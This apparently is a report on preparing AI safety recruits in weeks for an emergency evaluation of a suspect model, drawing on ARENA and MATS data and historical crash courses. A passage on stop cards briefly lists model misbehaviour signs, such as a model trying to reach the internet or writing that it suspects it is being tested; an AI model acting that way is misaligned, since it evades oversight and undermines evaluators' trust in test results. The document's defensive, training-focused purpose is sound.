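The rest of the year went less smoothly. Bailey moved into mechanistic interpretability, couldn't keep up with his partner in a two-week trial project, and gave up when they split the work. But he had already accepted six months of funding for another interpretability project, with the researcher Joseph Bloom. That also went badly at first, but improved when Bloom listed small engineering jobs he had been putting off and Bailey did them.

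Bailey says this is when he became "net useful to the project". He thought Bloom was better than him at the research and the engineering, but the tasks took little time to explain. Suppose a task would take Bloom an hour, and explaining it and checking the result takes him 15 minutes. Bailey saves Bloom 45 minutes even if he needs three hours to do the task. If explaining the task takes Bloom longer than doing it, delegating it slows him down.

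The UK government's AI taskforce hired him around the end of 2023 to work on evaluations, about 17 months after he began to study. Counting up to his first safety job would put his training time at more than 70 weeks, but he had been useful before then. He became useful by choosing better tasks, some of which he could probably have done much earlier. This is one man's judgment of his own work, and Bloom might have given a different date for when it became useful.

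Other cases are less detailed. Liza Tennant took part in ARENA's fifth run in spring 2025 and was a researcher at Google DeepMind when she returned to lecture to the seventh in January 2026. But she already specialised in reinforcement learning, and had given a guest lecture on it while taking the course. LASR Labs has taken physicists and chemists who had never worked directly on AI safety research, and Anthropic mentions successful fellows from physics, but neither gives dates for any of them.

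80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have sometimes moved into the field in less than a year, while others may need several years to build their skills. We mostly hear from people who succeeded, but one respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had been applying for safety positions for years and was starting to doubt that it was worthwhile.

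### Estimated times for the six jobs

None of this evidence measures time to usefulness directly, but it does allow a rough estimate for each job.

The evidence on how long it takes to learn to run an existing evaluation comes from ARENA, which teaches evaluations in one week. Participants in the fourth, fifth and seventh runs guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them 1.6, 1.3 and 1.6 weeks. They guessed that the week on transformers and interpretability would have taken more than three weeks alone. By these estimates, evaluation is the quickest part of the course to learn and the part that depends least on attending in person. But those participants had already done other weeks of the course, and eight of the 28 in the fifth run were alignment researchers. A recruit would need some extra time to learn the background and then to practise on tests with known results.

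There is no good measurement of how long recruits take to learn to build a new evaluation. ARENA's participants design small ones during their week on evaluations, but ARENA hasn't reported whether a safety team could use them. Bailey's deception experiment took two days, but it came after months of study. The estimate below allows time for a recruit to design a test, have an experienced researcher find its faults, and try again at least once.

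There are two useful figures, both fairly old, for how long it takes to reproduce a published result. *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019) says that a beginner normally needs one to six weeks of full-time work to replicate a paper. 80,000 Hours quotes a rough test that Google DeepMind's safety team once offered for prospective research engineers, which was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in "a few hundred hours". If that means 200 to 400 hours, it is five to ten weeks of full-time work. Both figures apply to people who already know some machine learning, so most recruits would have to learn the basics first.

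How soon a recruit becomes useful as an engineer on someone else's project depends heavily on whether they know the code. The 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned knew it, and since most of their teams finished within about three months, many of them must have been useful well before that. As for outsiders, 80,000 Hours reports that an Anthropic hiring manager would immediately interview anyone who, with a few weeks' work, could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one, which would take a very good engineer. For permanent posts, the employers MATS interviewed in 2024 allowed six months or more.

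Leading a project takes longer. The 26 weeks to a first publication at MATS are a reasonable lower limit, since those participants had passed two rounds of selection and still had mentors. Experienced people's opinions are almost the only evidence on how long it takes to learn to set a research direction. LASR Labs tells applicants that learning to see which projects are promising "often takes many years", and the programs' results don't contradict this.

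The table gives the estimates, which are judgments, and other people could reasonably choose different numbers. They assume a well-chosen recruit working full-time, with the material written in advance and someone available to answer questions. Most recruits should fall within the range, but some will take longer.

| Job | Estimated time to usefulness | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running an existing evaluation | 1–3 weeks | Moderate: several ARENA runs, but participants' own guesses |
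| Building a new evaluation | 4–10 weeks | Weak: inferred from the jobs on either side of it |
| Reproducing a result | 4–12 weeks | Moderate: two expert estimates from before today's AI agents |
| Engineering on someone else's project | 2–4 weeks for people who know the code; 6–16 weeks for others | Weak: one company's reassignment, one personal account, employers' opinions |
| Leading a project | 6–18 months | Moderate for the lower limit, weak for the upper |
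| Setting a research direction | 2 years or more | Very weak: opinion only |

AI agents could shorten several of these times. Carey's figure dates from 2019, when a beginner had to write and debug every line of a replication. An agent can now do much of that in a day, though the recruit still has to tell whether it reproduced the result or only something similar. The ranges for reproduction and engineering are therefore more likely to be too long than too short. The ranges for leading a project probably haven't changed as much, because that work depends on judgment.

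The estimate for running evaluations could be too short for recruits with less programming experience, because ARENA's participants are already good Python programmers when they arrive. A physicist who mostly writes short analysis scripts might need the full three weeks, and perhaps a fourth to become comfortable with the software.

In the six-week emergency described earlier, a recruit who can run existing evaluations after three weeks has three weeks left to help. One who trains from the first day to build new evaluations might be ready in week four, but could just as easily be ready in week ten, after the decision about the model has been made. That is another reason to start recruits on existing evaluations.

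## What compressed courses in other fields achieved

No alignment program has had to work to a tight deadline, but universities, hospitals, a wartime codebreaking service and the Manhattan Project have all had to teach difficult material quickly. The most careful study of any of these courses found no detectable benefit.

### Boot camps for doctoral students

Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, followed 294 students who started doctorates in the life sciences at 53 American institutions in autumn 2014. In the summer before or after their first year, 48 of them took either a boot camp, typically two days to two weeks long, or a bridge program of four to eight weeks. The courses mostly taught data analysis, programming, experimental design and academic writing.

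Earlier studies of such courses had mainly asked participants whether they found them useful. Feldon's team instead collected a research proposal or report from each student before the doctorate and at the end of the first and second years. Two biologists scored each piece, without knowing who wrote it, on skills such as framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls and drawing conclusions from data. The team also checked the students' publications and surveyed their confidence and sense of belonging.

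The study made 115 comparisons between students who had taken a course and students who hadn't. Two differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05), or four when the analysis controlled for research experience, ethnicity and international status. All of them favoured the students who hadn't taken a course. But chance alone would produce about six significant results in that many tests, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

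Blind scoring of real work is much better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but the result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Nobody assigned the students to courses at random, and 48 is a small group. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is roughly √(1/48 + 1/246), or 0.16 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detection, a benefit must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which here is 0.44 standard deviations. A benefit that large would put the average boot camp student ahead of about two-thirds of the others. The study could easily have missed a smaller one. None of the measures in the paper tests programming directly, although 23 of the 48 had studied it.

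Feldon and colleagues had expected no difference, because people usually learn more when the same teaching is spread over a longer period. They cite a comparison in which first-year college students who took a statistics course over six months outscored others who covered the same content in eight weeks. Learners often don't notice the benefit of a longer course, and take a course's intensity as a sign that it is working. Participants' praise for ARENA's teaching may likewise reflect the course's intensity rather than how much they learned.

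The paper also suggests that the courses may have taught skills in the wrong order. Doctoral students seem to make little progress in experimental design and data analysis until they can use published research to frame a testable question. If that is also true in alignment, teaching recruits to design tests before they know which dangers to test for may waste a week.

### The reply from the Carpentries

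The Carpentries are a volunteer organisation that teaches researchers programming and data skills, often in two-day workshops. Word (2017) replied to the study on their behalf in *When Do Workshops Work?*. She agreed that longer courses are better when people can take them. Short courses are for when there are too few instructors or learners can't wait for next semester, and both would be true in an emergency.

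Her main complaint was that the study pooled courses with different aims. If the 48 students divided among four kinds of course, each kind had only about a dozen. The effect of a course that taught grant writing well would hardly show up in an average with three that never taught it.

Word also pointed out that everyone in the study went on to a doctorate, which may have taught the same things again. Students who had skipped the boot camp had plenty of time to catch up. This is the more important objection for an emergency course, because Feldon's team took its measurements most of a year or more after the training, when a six-week emergency would be over. A two-month lead over peers that lasted a single summer would make little difference to a doctoral program but could be very valuable in an emergency. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of courses for junior ear, nose and throat surgeons,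 found benefits over periods of less than six months and called the lasting effects uncertain.

Word's own evidence is weaker than Feldon's. In a survey of 530 people who had taken a workshop, 77% said they were more confident with the tools than before, and the share using them daily had risen by 14.5 percentage points. She argues, reasonably, that people can report their own working habits better than their own skill. But people who gave up on the tools had less reason to answer the survey.

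Her account of how the Carpentries design a workshop is more useful. They teach only skills that learners can pick up quickly and use at once. The instructor writes code live while everyone follows along, and anyone who gets stuck puts up a coloured sticky note to call a helper. Instructors also make mistakes in front of the class and fix them, since learners will do most of their learning alone afterwards. All of this would suit a lesson on running evaluation software.

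Feldon and colleagues saw reason to distrust teaching staff's praise for short courses, noting that staff liked them partly because the courses took up less of their time. In an emergency, though, saving experienced people's time is one of the main purposes of a course.

### Japanese in five months at Bedford

When Britain went to war with Japan in December 1941, its codebreaking service at Bletchley Park had far too few people who could read Japanese. Language experts said it would take at least three years to train more, according to *Brigadier John Tiltman* (2007), a US National Security Agency history. MK Heritage, a local history site, reports instead that the School of Oriental and African Studies first said five years, then agreed under pressure to a two-year course. John Tiltman, one of the service's leading codebreakers, thought six months would be enough.

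Tiltman had some reason to think so. In 1933 he had taught himself basic Japanese and broken a code used by Japan's military attachés, after two retired diplomats who knew the language had failed. The experts were estimating how long it takes to train a linguist, but Tiltman needed people who could read intercepted military messages, which used a limited and repetitive vocabulary, so he left out spoken Japanese.

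Oswald Tuck, a retired naval captain, designed the course and taught it in rooms above a gas company's showroom in Bedford. The first class of 23 ran from 2 February to 27 June 1942, a little under five months. The School of Oriental and African Studies needed just over a year to teach people enough spoken Japanese to interrogate prisoners, so Tuck's course may have saved a good deal of time by leaving out speech.

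Selection was strict. Most students of science and modern languages had already gone into war work, but nobody had found a use for classicists, so Tiltman could take the best of them. Wilson (2018), in *Lloyd-Jones, Peter Hugh Jefferd, 1922-2009*, writes that the Oxford recruits had done well in recent examinations and had been recommended by A. D. Lindsay, the head of Balliol College. They knew no Japanese but had already mastered Latin and Greek. Melinsky, in an extract from *A Code-breaker's Tale*, recalls an interviewer asking him whether he played chess, did crosswords or could read music.

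Melinsky's class of 30 worked from nine to five and on Saturday mornings, then learned a dozen or so new words every evening. Five months at that pace is roughly 800 hours of lessons, compared with 240 in six 40-hour weeks. The course was very fast by the standards of language teaching, but it would have finished more than three months too late for a six-week emergency. Even then its graduates weren't quite ready, as one of them mentions a short cryptography course afterwards in an account published by Bletchley Park.

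The military also tried shorter courses. *Books*, All the Anime's review of Peter Kornicki's history of this training, mentions some that took only eleven weeks. The director of one said that after five weeks some students were "carried away screaming". The remark is second-hand and perhaps partly a joke, but it suggests that Tiltman's course could not have been much shorter.

The graduates went to work at Bletchley Park, in the Foreign Office and for the Indian government. Critics complained that they couldn't speak Japanese and missed nuances. Tiltman mostly ignored this because he had never intended to teach either. NSA calls the course a great success but gives no error rates or test scores. The repeat courses are better evidence. The service ran ten more, training over 220 people in all, and some of the best early students stayed on to teach. An organisation that relied on its translators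 would probably not have kept asking for more of them if they were bad at the job.

### Serber's lectures at Los Alamos

In April 1943 about fifty physicists and engineers arrived at a secret laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the first atomic bomb. Robert Serber was one of the few who knew how the whole program fitted together, according to Physics Today's *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*. He had worked closely with the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and had taken part in a workshop on the bomb the summer before. Linda Hall Library records that Oppenheimer asked him to explain to the new arrivals what was known so far.

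Serber taught his course at Los Alamos in five lectures over two weeks. *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber, 2020), which publishes the lecture notes, calls it an "indoctrination course". The physicist Edward Condon wrote up the lectures, and the laboratory labelled the notes LA-1. They became the first document that later recruits received, according to the catalogue entry for Serber's *The Los Alamos primer*.

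Five lectures were enough because the audience already knew physics. They needed to hear what others had learned since the discovery of fission in late 1938, and which problems were still open. Condon wrote this down, so later arrivals could catch up without taking more of Serber's time. How much time the lectures saved is unknown, and able physicists would presumably have picked up most of the facts from their colleagues eventually.

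In an alignment emergency, the people most like Serber's audience would be safety researchers on loan from other organisations. They could read a briefing on the suspect model and start work the next day. The same briefing would be much less help to a physicist new to AI safety, just as someone who had never studied physics would have got little from LA-1. The briefing would still be worth writing, but it can't replace the course.

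### Retraining hospital staff for intensive care

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals had to move staff into intensive care much faster than they could train specialists. *Rapid cycle training for non-critical care physicians* describes a crash course at a teaching hospital in a developing country for doctors without formal critical care training. The doctors first studied online, and only those who passed the online part could register for practical sessions with simulated patients. Afterwards they worked in a COVID-19 unit, supervised by a certified critical care specialist.

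The 65 doctors and trainees in the study raised their average score on a 20-question test from 14.9 to 18.8. They already got about three-quarters of the questions right before the course, which isn't surprising for doctors but would be for most people new to alignment. The study measured knowledge, simulated skills and confidence, but not patient outcomes.

In Britain, 805 health professionals completed a one-day course on rehabilitating intensive care patients, according to *Mixed methods evaluation of the impact of the COVID-19 ICU remote-learning rehabilitation*. Their self-rated confidence rose from 2.78 to 4.14 out of 5, which is the kind of evidence Feldon and colleagues distrust. It was clever, though, to use tutors who couldn't work on the wards. They were critical care professionals who were shielding, which meant staying away from patients because an infection would be especially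 dangerous for them.

*Applying the WHO-ICRC BEC course to train emergency and inpatient healthcare workers* reports on 32 staff at two hospitals in Sierra Leone who took a standard course in basic emergency care. Their average score on a knowledge test rose from 53% before the course to 85% after it. Only 15 of them took the test again six months later, and they averaged 73%. On those averages, staff kept about 60% of the gain, though the 15 may have been the keenest.

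Training for nurses who moved into intensive care without experience there had more modest aims. According to one person interviewed for *Challenges of Redeployment to ICU*, the trainers were "teaching them to be safe at the bedside", and didn't expect them to think like critical care nurses. Each nurse had a few readings to watch, such as the patient's blood oxygen, and clear instructions to call for help if one crossed a set threshold. Laminated sheets beside the bed covered the critical procedures. The trainers also tried not to overload the nurses, so that they wouldn't be afraid to come back for another shift.

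With this arrangement, a nurse had to know only whom to call about an abnormal reading, not what it meant. Recruits running an evaluation could have a similar card listing when to stop and call a mentor. The list might include the model trying to reach the internet, a test with a known result giving a different result, or the model writing that it suspects it is being tested. This is only a suggestion, and it would need testing before an emergency.

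### How far alignment work resembles these cases

The Bedford course and the hospital courses prepared people for a narrow task, chose people who already had much of the ability it required, and then put them to work where someone more experienced could catch their mistakes. We should be careful about concluding that this is why they worked, since courses that failed are less likely to have left a record. The doctoral students in Feldon's boot camps were also selected and had supervisors, yet the boot camps showed no benefit. Many of the camps seem to have lacked one narrow task that the students would start on straight away. Feldon's study differs from the others in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that selection and supervision aren't enough without a narrow task.

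Running an existing evaluation is narrow enough to teach in a compressed course, because the software and settings are known in advance. Recruits could skip most of the mathematics, much as Tiltman's students skipped conversation. But military messages kept using the same phrases, and doctors know what a low oxygen reading means, whereas an AI model may misbehave in a way that no existing test covers, and there may be no agreed score at which people should start to worry. Recruits can therefore take on only the work that someone has already turned into a procedure.

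Supervision is harder to arrange, but an incident from Tiltman's earlier career in India shows why even people who are good at the job need it. In 1925 a translator read an intercepted Soviet message as asking what Moscow planned to do "with a view to the occupation of Waziristan", a region the British considered their own. This caused alarm until Tiltman, who knew less Russian than the translator but was more careful, rechecked the message and saw that the phrase was "in view of the occupation". The Soviet ambassador was asking how to respond to a British expedition. A recruit who reads hundreds of model transcripts will make similar mistakes, and some will be just as alarming.

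Hospitals had certified specialists to supervise the newcomers, but alignment's few mentors would already be busy. For the teaching, at least, a course can use people who aren't needed for other work. Tuck had retired from the navy, his assistants had only just finished the course themselves, and the British rehabilitation tutors couldn't go onto the wards. Recent ARENA and MATS participants who are still looking for safety jobs might fill the same role by helping with set exercises, but they couldn't replace the mentors.

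None of these cases gives reason to think that a compressed course can train people to lead research. Even Tiltman, who was optimistic about teaching Japanese, believed that codebreakers were "born, not made". He set up a basic course for new arrivals but thought it could only develop talent they already had. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* compares students in a two-year research program with students in an accelerated one-year version. The two groups had similar grades and were about equally likely to go on to graduate school. But the two-year students had higher ratings for research skills and more publications, so compressing the program hurt the research. The estimate of 6 to 18 months for leading a project should stay the same.

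It is less clear whether an emergency course could select students as well as Tiltman did. He was looking for people who could learn a difficult language quickly, and their exam results in Latin and Greek showed that they had already learned two. It isn't obvious what evidence would identify people who can notice that a model's good score is misleading. The codebreakers also had a head start, because they began looking for people before the war. They gave 24 scholars from Oxford and Cambridge a week-long introduction to the work and placed them on a reserve list.

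## Selecting recruits in days instead of months

The codebreakers had a reserve list, so they could skip the selection step, which takes ARENA and MATS longer than the teaching. ARENA opened applications for its seventh run on 30 September 2025 and closed them on 18 October. Applicants took a coding test between 1 and 10 November and had interviews between 12 and 21 November. ARENA sent its decisions on 24 November and began teaching on 5 January 2026. Recruits who applied on the first day waited almost 14 weeks to start a five-week course.

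MATS takes longer than ARENA. It opened applications for its winter 2027 program on 18 August 2026, and the program is scheduled to start 22 weeks later, on 19 January. If an emergency lasted six weeks, recruits chosen on ARENA's calendar would start the course eight weeks after the emergency ended.

### Where the weeks go

Testing people takes up little of this time. ARENA's coding test and interview probably take each applicant a few hours. Most of the eight weeks before the decision is spent waiting for busy people to find a free evening and for staff to read applications. If ARENA interviewed 100 of its roughly 370 applicants for half an hour each, seven people could finish the 50 hours of interviews in a day.

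The six weeks between the decision and the first day are harder to cut, because people need time to arrange travel and time off work. Even with that much notice, 9 of the 34 people ARENA selected couldn't attend, for personal reasons. ARENA also offered places to four people who had impressed it in earlier rounds, which brought the class to 29.

If the same share dropped out of an emergency course, the organisers would have to invite 136 people to get 100. With only a few days' notice, they might have to invite many more. But an engineer who wouldn't leave a job for a career course might leave it for an emergency, and the employer might agree. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so the organisers should invite more people than they have places for and keep a waiting list.

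### What the two programs test

ARENA mainly selects for technical ability, especially in programming, and for the likelihood that an applicant will go into AI safety rather than general AI development, where the skills it teaches are also useful. Its coding test resembles the short puzzles that software companies give job applicants. The organizers of an emergency course can give less weight to career plans, because recruits go straight to a safety job, but they have to be more careful about whom they trust with an unreleased model.

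MATS also tests reasoning and research judgment, and considers mentors' opinions of the applicants. It starts with written answers and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants for experimental research who pass this stage take one or two more assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. Mentors read the remaining applications, often set their own interviews or tasks, and rank the people they want. MATS contacts referees only for candidates who pass the first stage.

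MATS used AI for much of the early sorting of applicants to its summer 2026 cohort. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 1,991 passed a first screen by a language model. A model then graded applications against written criteria. For experimental research, half of the combined score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. Mentors received 804 applications and ranked 189 applicants, and MATS made 126 offers.

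An emergency course could copy the automated stages, since a model can presumably grade 2,000 applications overnight. The mentors would be working on the emergency, so they couldn't do their review.

### How well the tests predict good work

The most detailed evidence comes from MATS (2026), a collection of 31 statistical analyses dated 10 May. It is unsigned and hosted on a website separate from MATS's own, and its text sometimes contradicts its tables. The figures here come from the tables and aren't reliable enough to justify a decision on their own.

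MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three cohorts that took the same commercial coding test. If we pick one admitted and one rejected applicant at random from each cohort, the admitted one has the higher score about 71%, 70% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This comparison is partly circular because MATS used the scores when it chose whom to admit.

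Mentors later rated the fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The correlation between coding scores and overall ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts, and about −0.09 when pooled, with a 95% range of roughly −0.23 to 0.06. Among people who got into MATS, a higher coding score did not go with better ratings.

The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts, although the text beside the table gives the figure as less than 25%. The table's figures are probably too high. A statistical model fitted to 55 people, using nine items of information unrelated to the ratings, would still explain about 17% (9/54) of the variation by chance.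 The analysis appears to have used five items for the first cohort and nine for the other two. If so, the standard correction lowers the figures to roughly zero, 24% and 12%.

Mentors' ratings are also a crude measure. A single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the four scores, which suggests that mentors who like a fellow's work give high scores on all four. The ratings don't measure how soon anyone became useful.

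A comment written on MATS's behalf, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, says the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 and that mentor ratings have consistently risen. But the May 2026 analyses show average ratings almost flat over four cohorts, between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. If the ratings really are flat, either mentors now expect more or the extra selectivity has achieved less than MATS hoped.

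*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports a similar failure at a student fellowship. One reader replied that the result didn't show the organisers' criteria were unhelpful. The same objection applies to MATS's figures.

### What admitted people can't show

Mentors rated only fellows who had already passed the selection process, a limitation statisticians call restricted range. A coding test may be very good at identifying people who can't program, yet show no correlation with mentor ratings among those admitted, because nearly all of them can program.

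The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *R* be the correlation among all applicants, and suppose a program selects on the test alone, so that the scores of those admitted have only *k* times the original spread. The correlation among those admitted is then:

*Rk* / √(1 − *R*² + *R*²*k*²)

If *R* is 0.3 and selection halves the spread, the correlation falls to 0.16. With 70 people, the margin of error is about 0.24 either way, so a test that was moderately useful for the whole pool could easily look worthless.

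MATS's combined application score shows the same pattern. In the whole summer 2026 pool, an applicant ranked by a mentor outscored an unranked one 82% of the time. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was only 68%. The 82% figure overstates how well the score predicts mentors' choices, since mentors never saw most applicants below the cutoff, while the 68% figure understates it because the weakest applicants had already been removed.

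Restricted range of this simple kind can weaken a correlation but not reverse it. A correlation can turn negative when a program lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. Suppose a program scores coding and research out of 10 and admits anyone whose total reaches 16. Someone with 6 for coding needs 10 for research, while someone with 10 for coding needs only 6. If mentors care mostly about research, the better programmers will get lower ratings on average, even though programming helps. This may have happened at MATS, where higher coding scores went with lower ratings for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts.

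The MATS figures give some reason not to use a coding test to rank people who can all program, though they don't prove that coding tests are useless. Another reason is that running an existing evaluation takes competent Python but little algorithmic brilliance. An emergency course should set the pass mark at the level the job requires and ignore differences in score above it. To find out whether the pass mark excludes capable people, the organisers could admit a few randomly chosen applicants from just below it during a rehearsal and see how they do.

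### AI help in tests

Anyone who designs a take-home test now has to account for AI use. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports promising results from the summer 2026 round, in which 393 applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the top-scoring group on this exercise and 12% of those in the bottom group. Scores on the exercise were almost unrelated to the combined application score (a correlation of 0.03), so the exercise seems to add new information.

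But MATS also flagged 24 people for misusing AI. Their average score was 64.2, nearly the same as the top group's 64.4. An emergency course that used this test without checking for AI misuse would have counted many of them among its best applicants.

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and mentors at MATS, takes the opposite approach and strongly recommends that his applicants use AI. He wants to see how well they will do as researchers with the tools they would really use (Nanda, 2025, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*). This approach suits an emergency course better because its recruits will work with agents every day. The test could give applicants an agent's report with several planted errors and ask them to find the errors using any tool they like. A model might find some of the errors too, so the organisers would need to try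 the test on current models and remove any errors those models catch.

### Three faster ways to choose

The quickest source of recruits is a pool of people screened in advance. In MATS's summer 2026 round, 678 people reached the mentors but received no offer, including 63 on the waiting list. ARENA's four late additions show on a small scale that a program can return to people it already knows. The organisers of an emergency course would need applicants' permission to keep their results, and would have to ask them every few months whether they were still available. Some of the strongest will have found safety jobs by the time an emergency comes, and their employers would need them.

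A program can set a low initial bar and then test people on the work itself in a short paid trial. Nanda's applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice. About 32 then enter a paid five-week online phase, with three weeks of part-time preparation followed by a two-week full-time research sprint in pairs. He takes about eight into the main program, largely based on the results of the sprint.

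The trial finds people whom an application form might miss. In one cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows had started with very little interpretability experience, and he reports that they did fantastically well. The trial also identifies good people he has no room for. Of the applicants he turned away from the same cohort, he helped 8 to 10 write papers from their sprint projects, and five found other mentors at MATS.

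MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares the trial with the central score for 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through MATS's central process for summer 2026. Mentors ranked five of the nine who passed the central screen and eight of the 14 who failed it, almost the same proportion. In this group, the central score didn't predict which trainees mentors ranked, but some of the rankings may have been Nanda's own, and 23 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

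The schedule in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) leaves 12 weeks between the end of the trial on 6 March and the start of the main program on 1 June. That gap is a matter of scheduling, and a trial for running evaluations could be much shorter than one for research. Three days would be enough for recruits to install the software, repeat a test with a known result and look for planted faults. The course has to teach these things first anyway, so recruits who pass lose no time.

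Nomination by trusted colleagues could take only a day or two. An engineering manager who has spent three years watching someone debug failing systems knows things about that person that no afternoon test can measure. The evidence from MATS is mildly encouraging. References from AI safety organisations predicted which applicants mentors would want better than other kinds of reference did. MATS could compare these references with mentors' later ratings in only one cohort, the subject of MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. In that cohort they predicted the ratings modestly, and most of what they predicted could be predicted from other parts of the application. Recruits new to AI safety won't have such references, so their nominations would have to come from elsewhere.

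Each method makes different mistakes. The table lists the likely ones, which are judgments because no program has compared the three methods directly.

| Method | Wrongly admits | Wrongly leaves out | How the mistakes would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool screened in advance | People whose skills are out of date or who no longer want to come | Good engineers who never applied to a safety program | Few people answer a practice call; some fail a short retest |
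| Low bar and paid trial | People who do well on a tidy exercise and badly on real work | Slow starters, and people who can't leave a job for an uncertain place | Supervisors find errors in later spot checks; borderline people kept on as a test do as well as the rest |
| Nomination | Friends, and people with a good reputation for a different kind of work | Able people without the right contacts | One nominator's recruits do worse than others on the same planted faults |

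Nominators tend to suggest people like themselves, which makes a mistaken nomination more dangerous than it looks. If a whole team comes from one company, its members may all overlook the same kind of fault. A trial catches individual selection mistakes well, but it uses staff time on everyone who fails, and the break-even calculation has to include that time.

It is probably best to combine them. The organisers would call the pool on the first day and ask engineering managers for nominations where the pool has too few candidates, especially experienced managers. Everyone would then take the same three-day trial, whoever recommended them. People who fail should still be paid, as Nanda's trainees are. An older MATS page lists the payment for those he turned down after five weeks as $4,800, but also lists the stipend for that phase as $4,200. Either sum is small compared with the cost of keeping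 an unsuitable recruit for six weeks.

### Delays a course can't remove

A recruit who passes the trial on Wednesday may still not be allowed to start work on Thursday. The best account of the possible delays is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025). It covers experts whom the US government might need in a national security crisis, but the same rules would apply to newcomers an agency wanted to hire.

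Hiring is the first obstacle. One route lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, but it typically takes three to six months and excludes companies, so it can't bring in anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI. Another lets agencies appoint consultants from anywhere, but they can't do the work of regular employees or fill staff shortages, which would rule out much of what recruits are needed for. A third group of rules allows quicker appointments, some limited to 30 to 60 days, but these still typically take weeks or months to arrange.

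Security clearance can take longer than hiring. A Secret clearance takes several months. The highest level, which gives access to specially restricted intelligence, takes at least six months and often a year or more. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little. Only US citizens are eligible for clearance, which excludes a large part of the country's AI workforce.

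Many engineers at AI companies hold shares in their employer, which creates conflicts of interest. Few would sell their shares for a few weeks of government work, and an engineer who keeps them has a financial reason to find fault with a rival's model. A special status for people who serve only a limited number of days a year relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules. Agencies can also keep people away from particular information or decisions, if agency lawyers have worked out how in advance.

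The Institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would keep their jobs, train together regularly, and complete their vetting and clearance before any crisis. The government could call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The United States had no such corps when the Institute made the proposal, and creating one would require political support and money.

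An emergency course run by an AI company for its own staff would avoid most of the federal rules. The company would still have to decide who may see an unreleased model, and outsiders would need contracts and accounts. The organisers can prepare these for everyone in the pool and give recruits publicly available models to practise on until their access comes through. If a government does set up a reserve corps, it could use one of the regular exercises to teach the first week of the course, so that members are trained as well as cleared before it calls them up.

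## Writing the background reading and technical exercises in advance

Once an emergency starts, nobody will have time to write lessons, so the reading and exercises have to be ready before the first recruit arrives. The material from BlueDot and ARENA is a good starting point, but it is meant for people planning a career, so an emergency course can leave out much of it.

### Teaching the context in two days

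Most BlueDot participants start with its *AGI Strategy* course. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most of the mental work people do. The course has the same mix of reading, writing and group discussion as BlueDot's technical course, and the intensive version takes five hours a day for five days. Participants look at how fast AI is improving, what incentives companies and governments face, how AI development could go badly, and what people have proposed to do about it.

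BlueDot Impact strongly recommends taking this course before its technical one. The order makes sense if Feldon's team was right that people struggle to design experiments until they can frame a question from published research. But the two courses together take 55 hours, or 11 days at BlueDot's pace, which is too long for a six-week emergency.

Recruits already have a job to do, so they can skip the material on finding a career and most of the material on incentives. If each of the six days of the technical course covers about one subject, keeping only evaluations and AI control would take ten hours. Another five hours on the main dangers would bring the total to 15, which fits into two full days.

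Participants can do the reading and writing without staff. In the discussions, BlueDot's facilitators answer technical questions, challenge participants' assumptions, and connect the reading to current work at AI companies and research organisations. A written list of common questions, or an AI tutor, could probably cover most of the technical questions. Challenging assumptions is harder, because someone has to notice when a recruit trusts a test result too readily.

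The written tasks could do part of this. Recruits could read a page of a model's output, write down what they think it shows, and give one other explanation. Then they could compare their answers with two or three that experienced researchers wrote in advance, including one on which the researchers disagree. With that preparation, they might need only one hour of discussion instead of two, though nobody has tested this. The facilitator could spend the hour on the current emergency, which no prewritten reading can cover.

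### ARENA's five weeks

In ARENA's optional first week, participants build neural networks in PyTorch and train them by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each part of the network contributed to it. Six of the 29 people in the seventh run already knew enough to skip that week.

In the week on transformers and interpretability, participants study how a language model generates text. They look for induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They also work through a paper on how a model completes a sentence like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to". Another exercise uses linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether the model's internal activity contains a piece of information.

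The reinforcement learning week starts with standard algorithms in simple environments and ends with RLHF on language models. Participants write the algorithms themselves, including PPO, which adjusts a model's behaviour in small steps towards more reward.

The evaluations week begins with threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause harm and what behaviour would give early warning of it. Participants then use a language model to generate test questions and run them with Inspect, a software library for evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build and test agents. For its eighth run, ARENA planned to add case studies of evaluations.

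For the capstone project, participants start from one of the course's paper-replication tutorials. ARENA suggests, for example, applying the method from the sentence-completion paper to a different behaviour.

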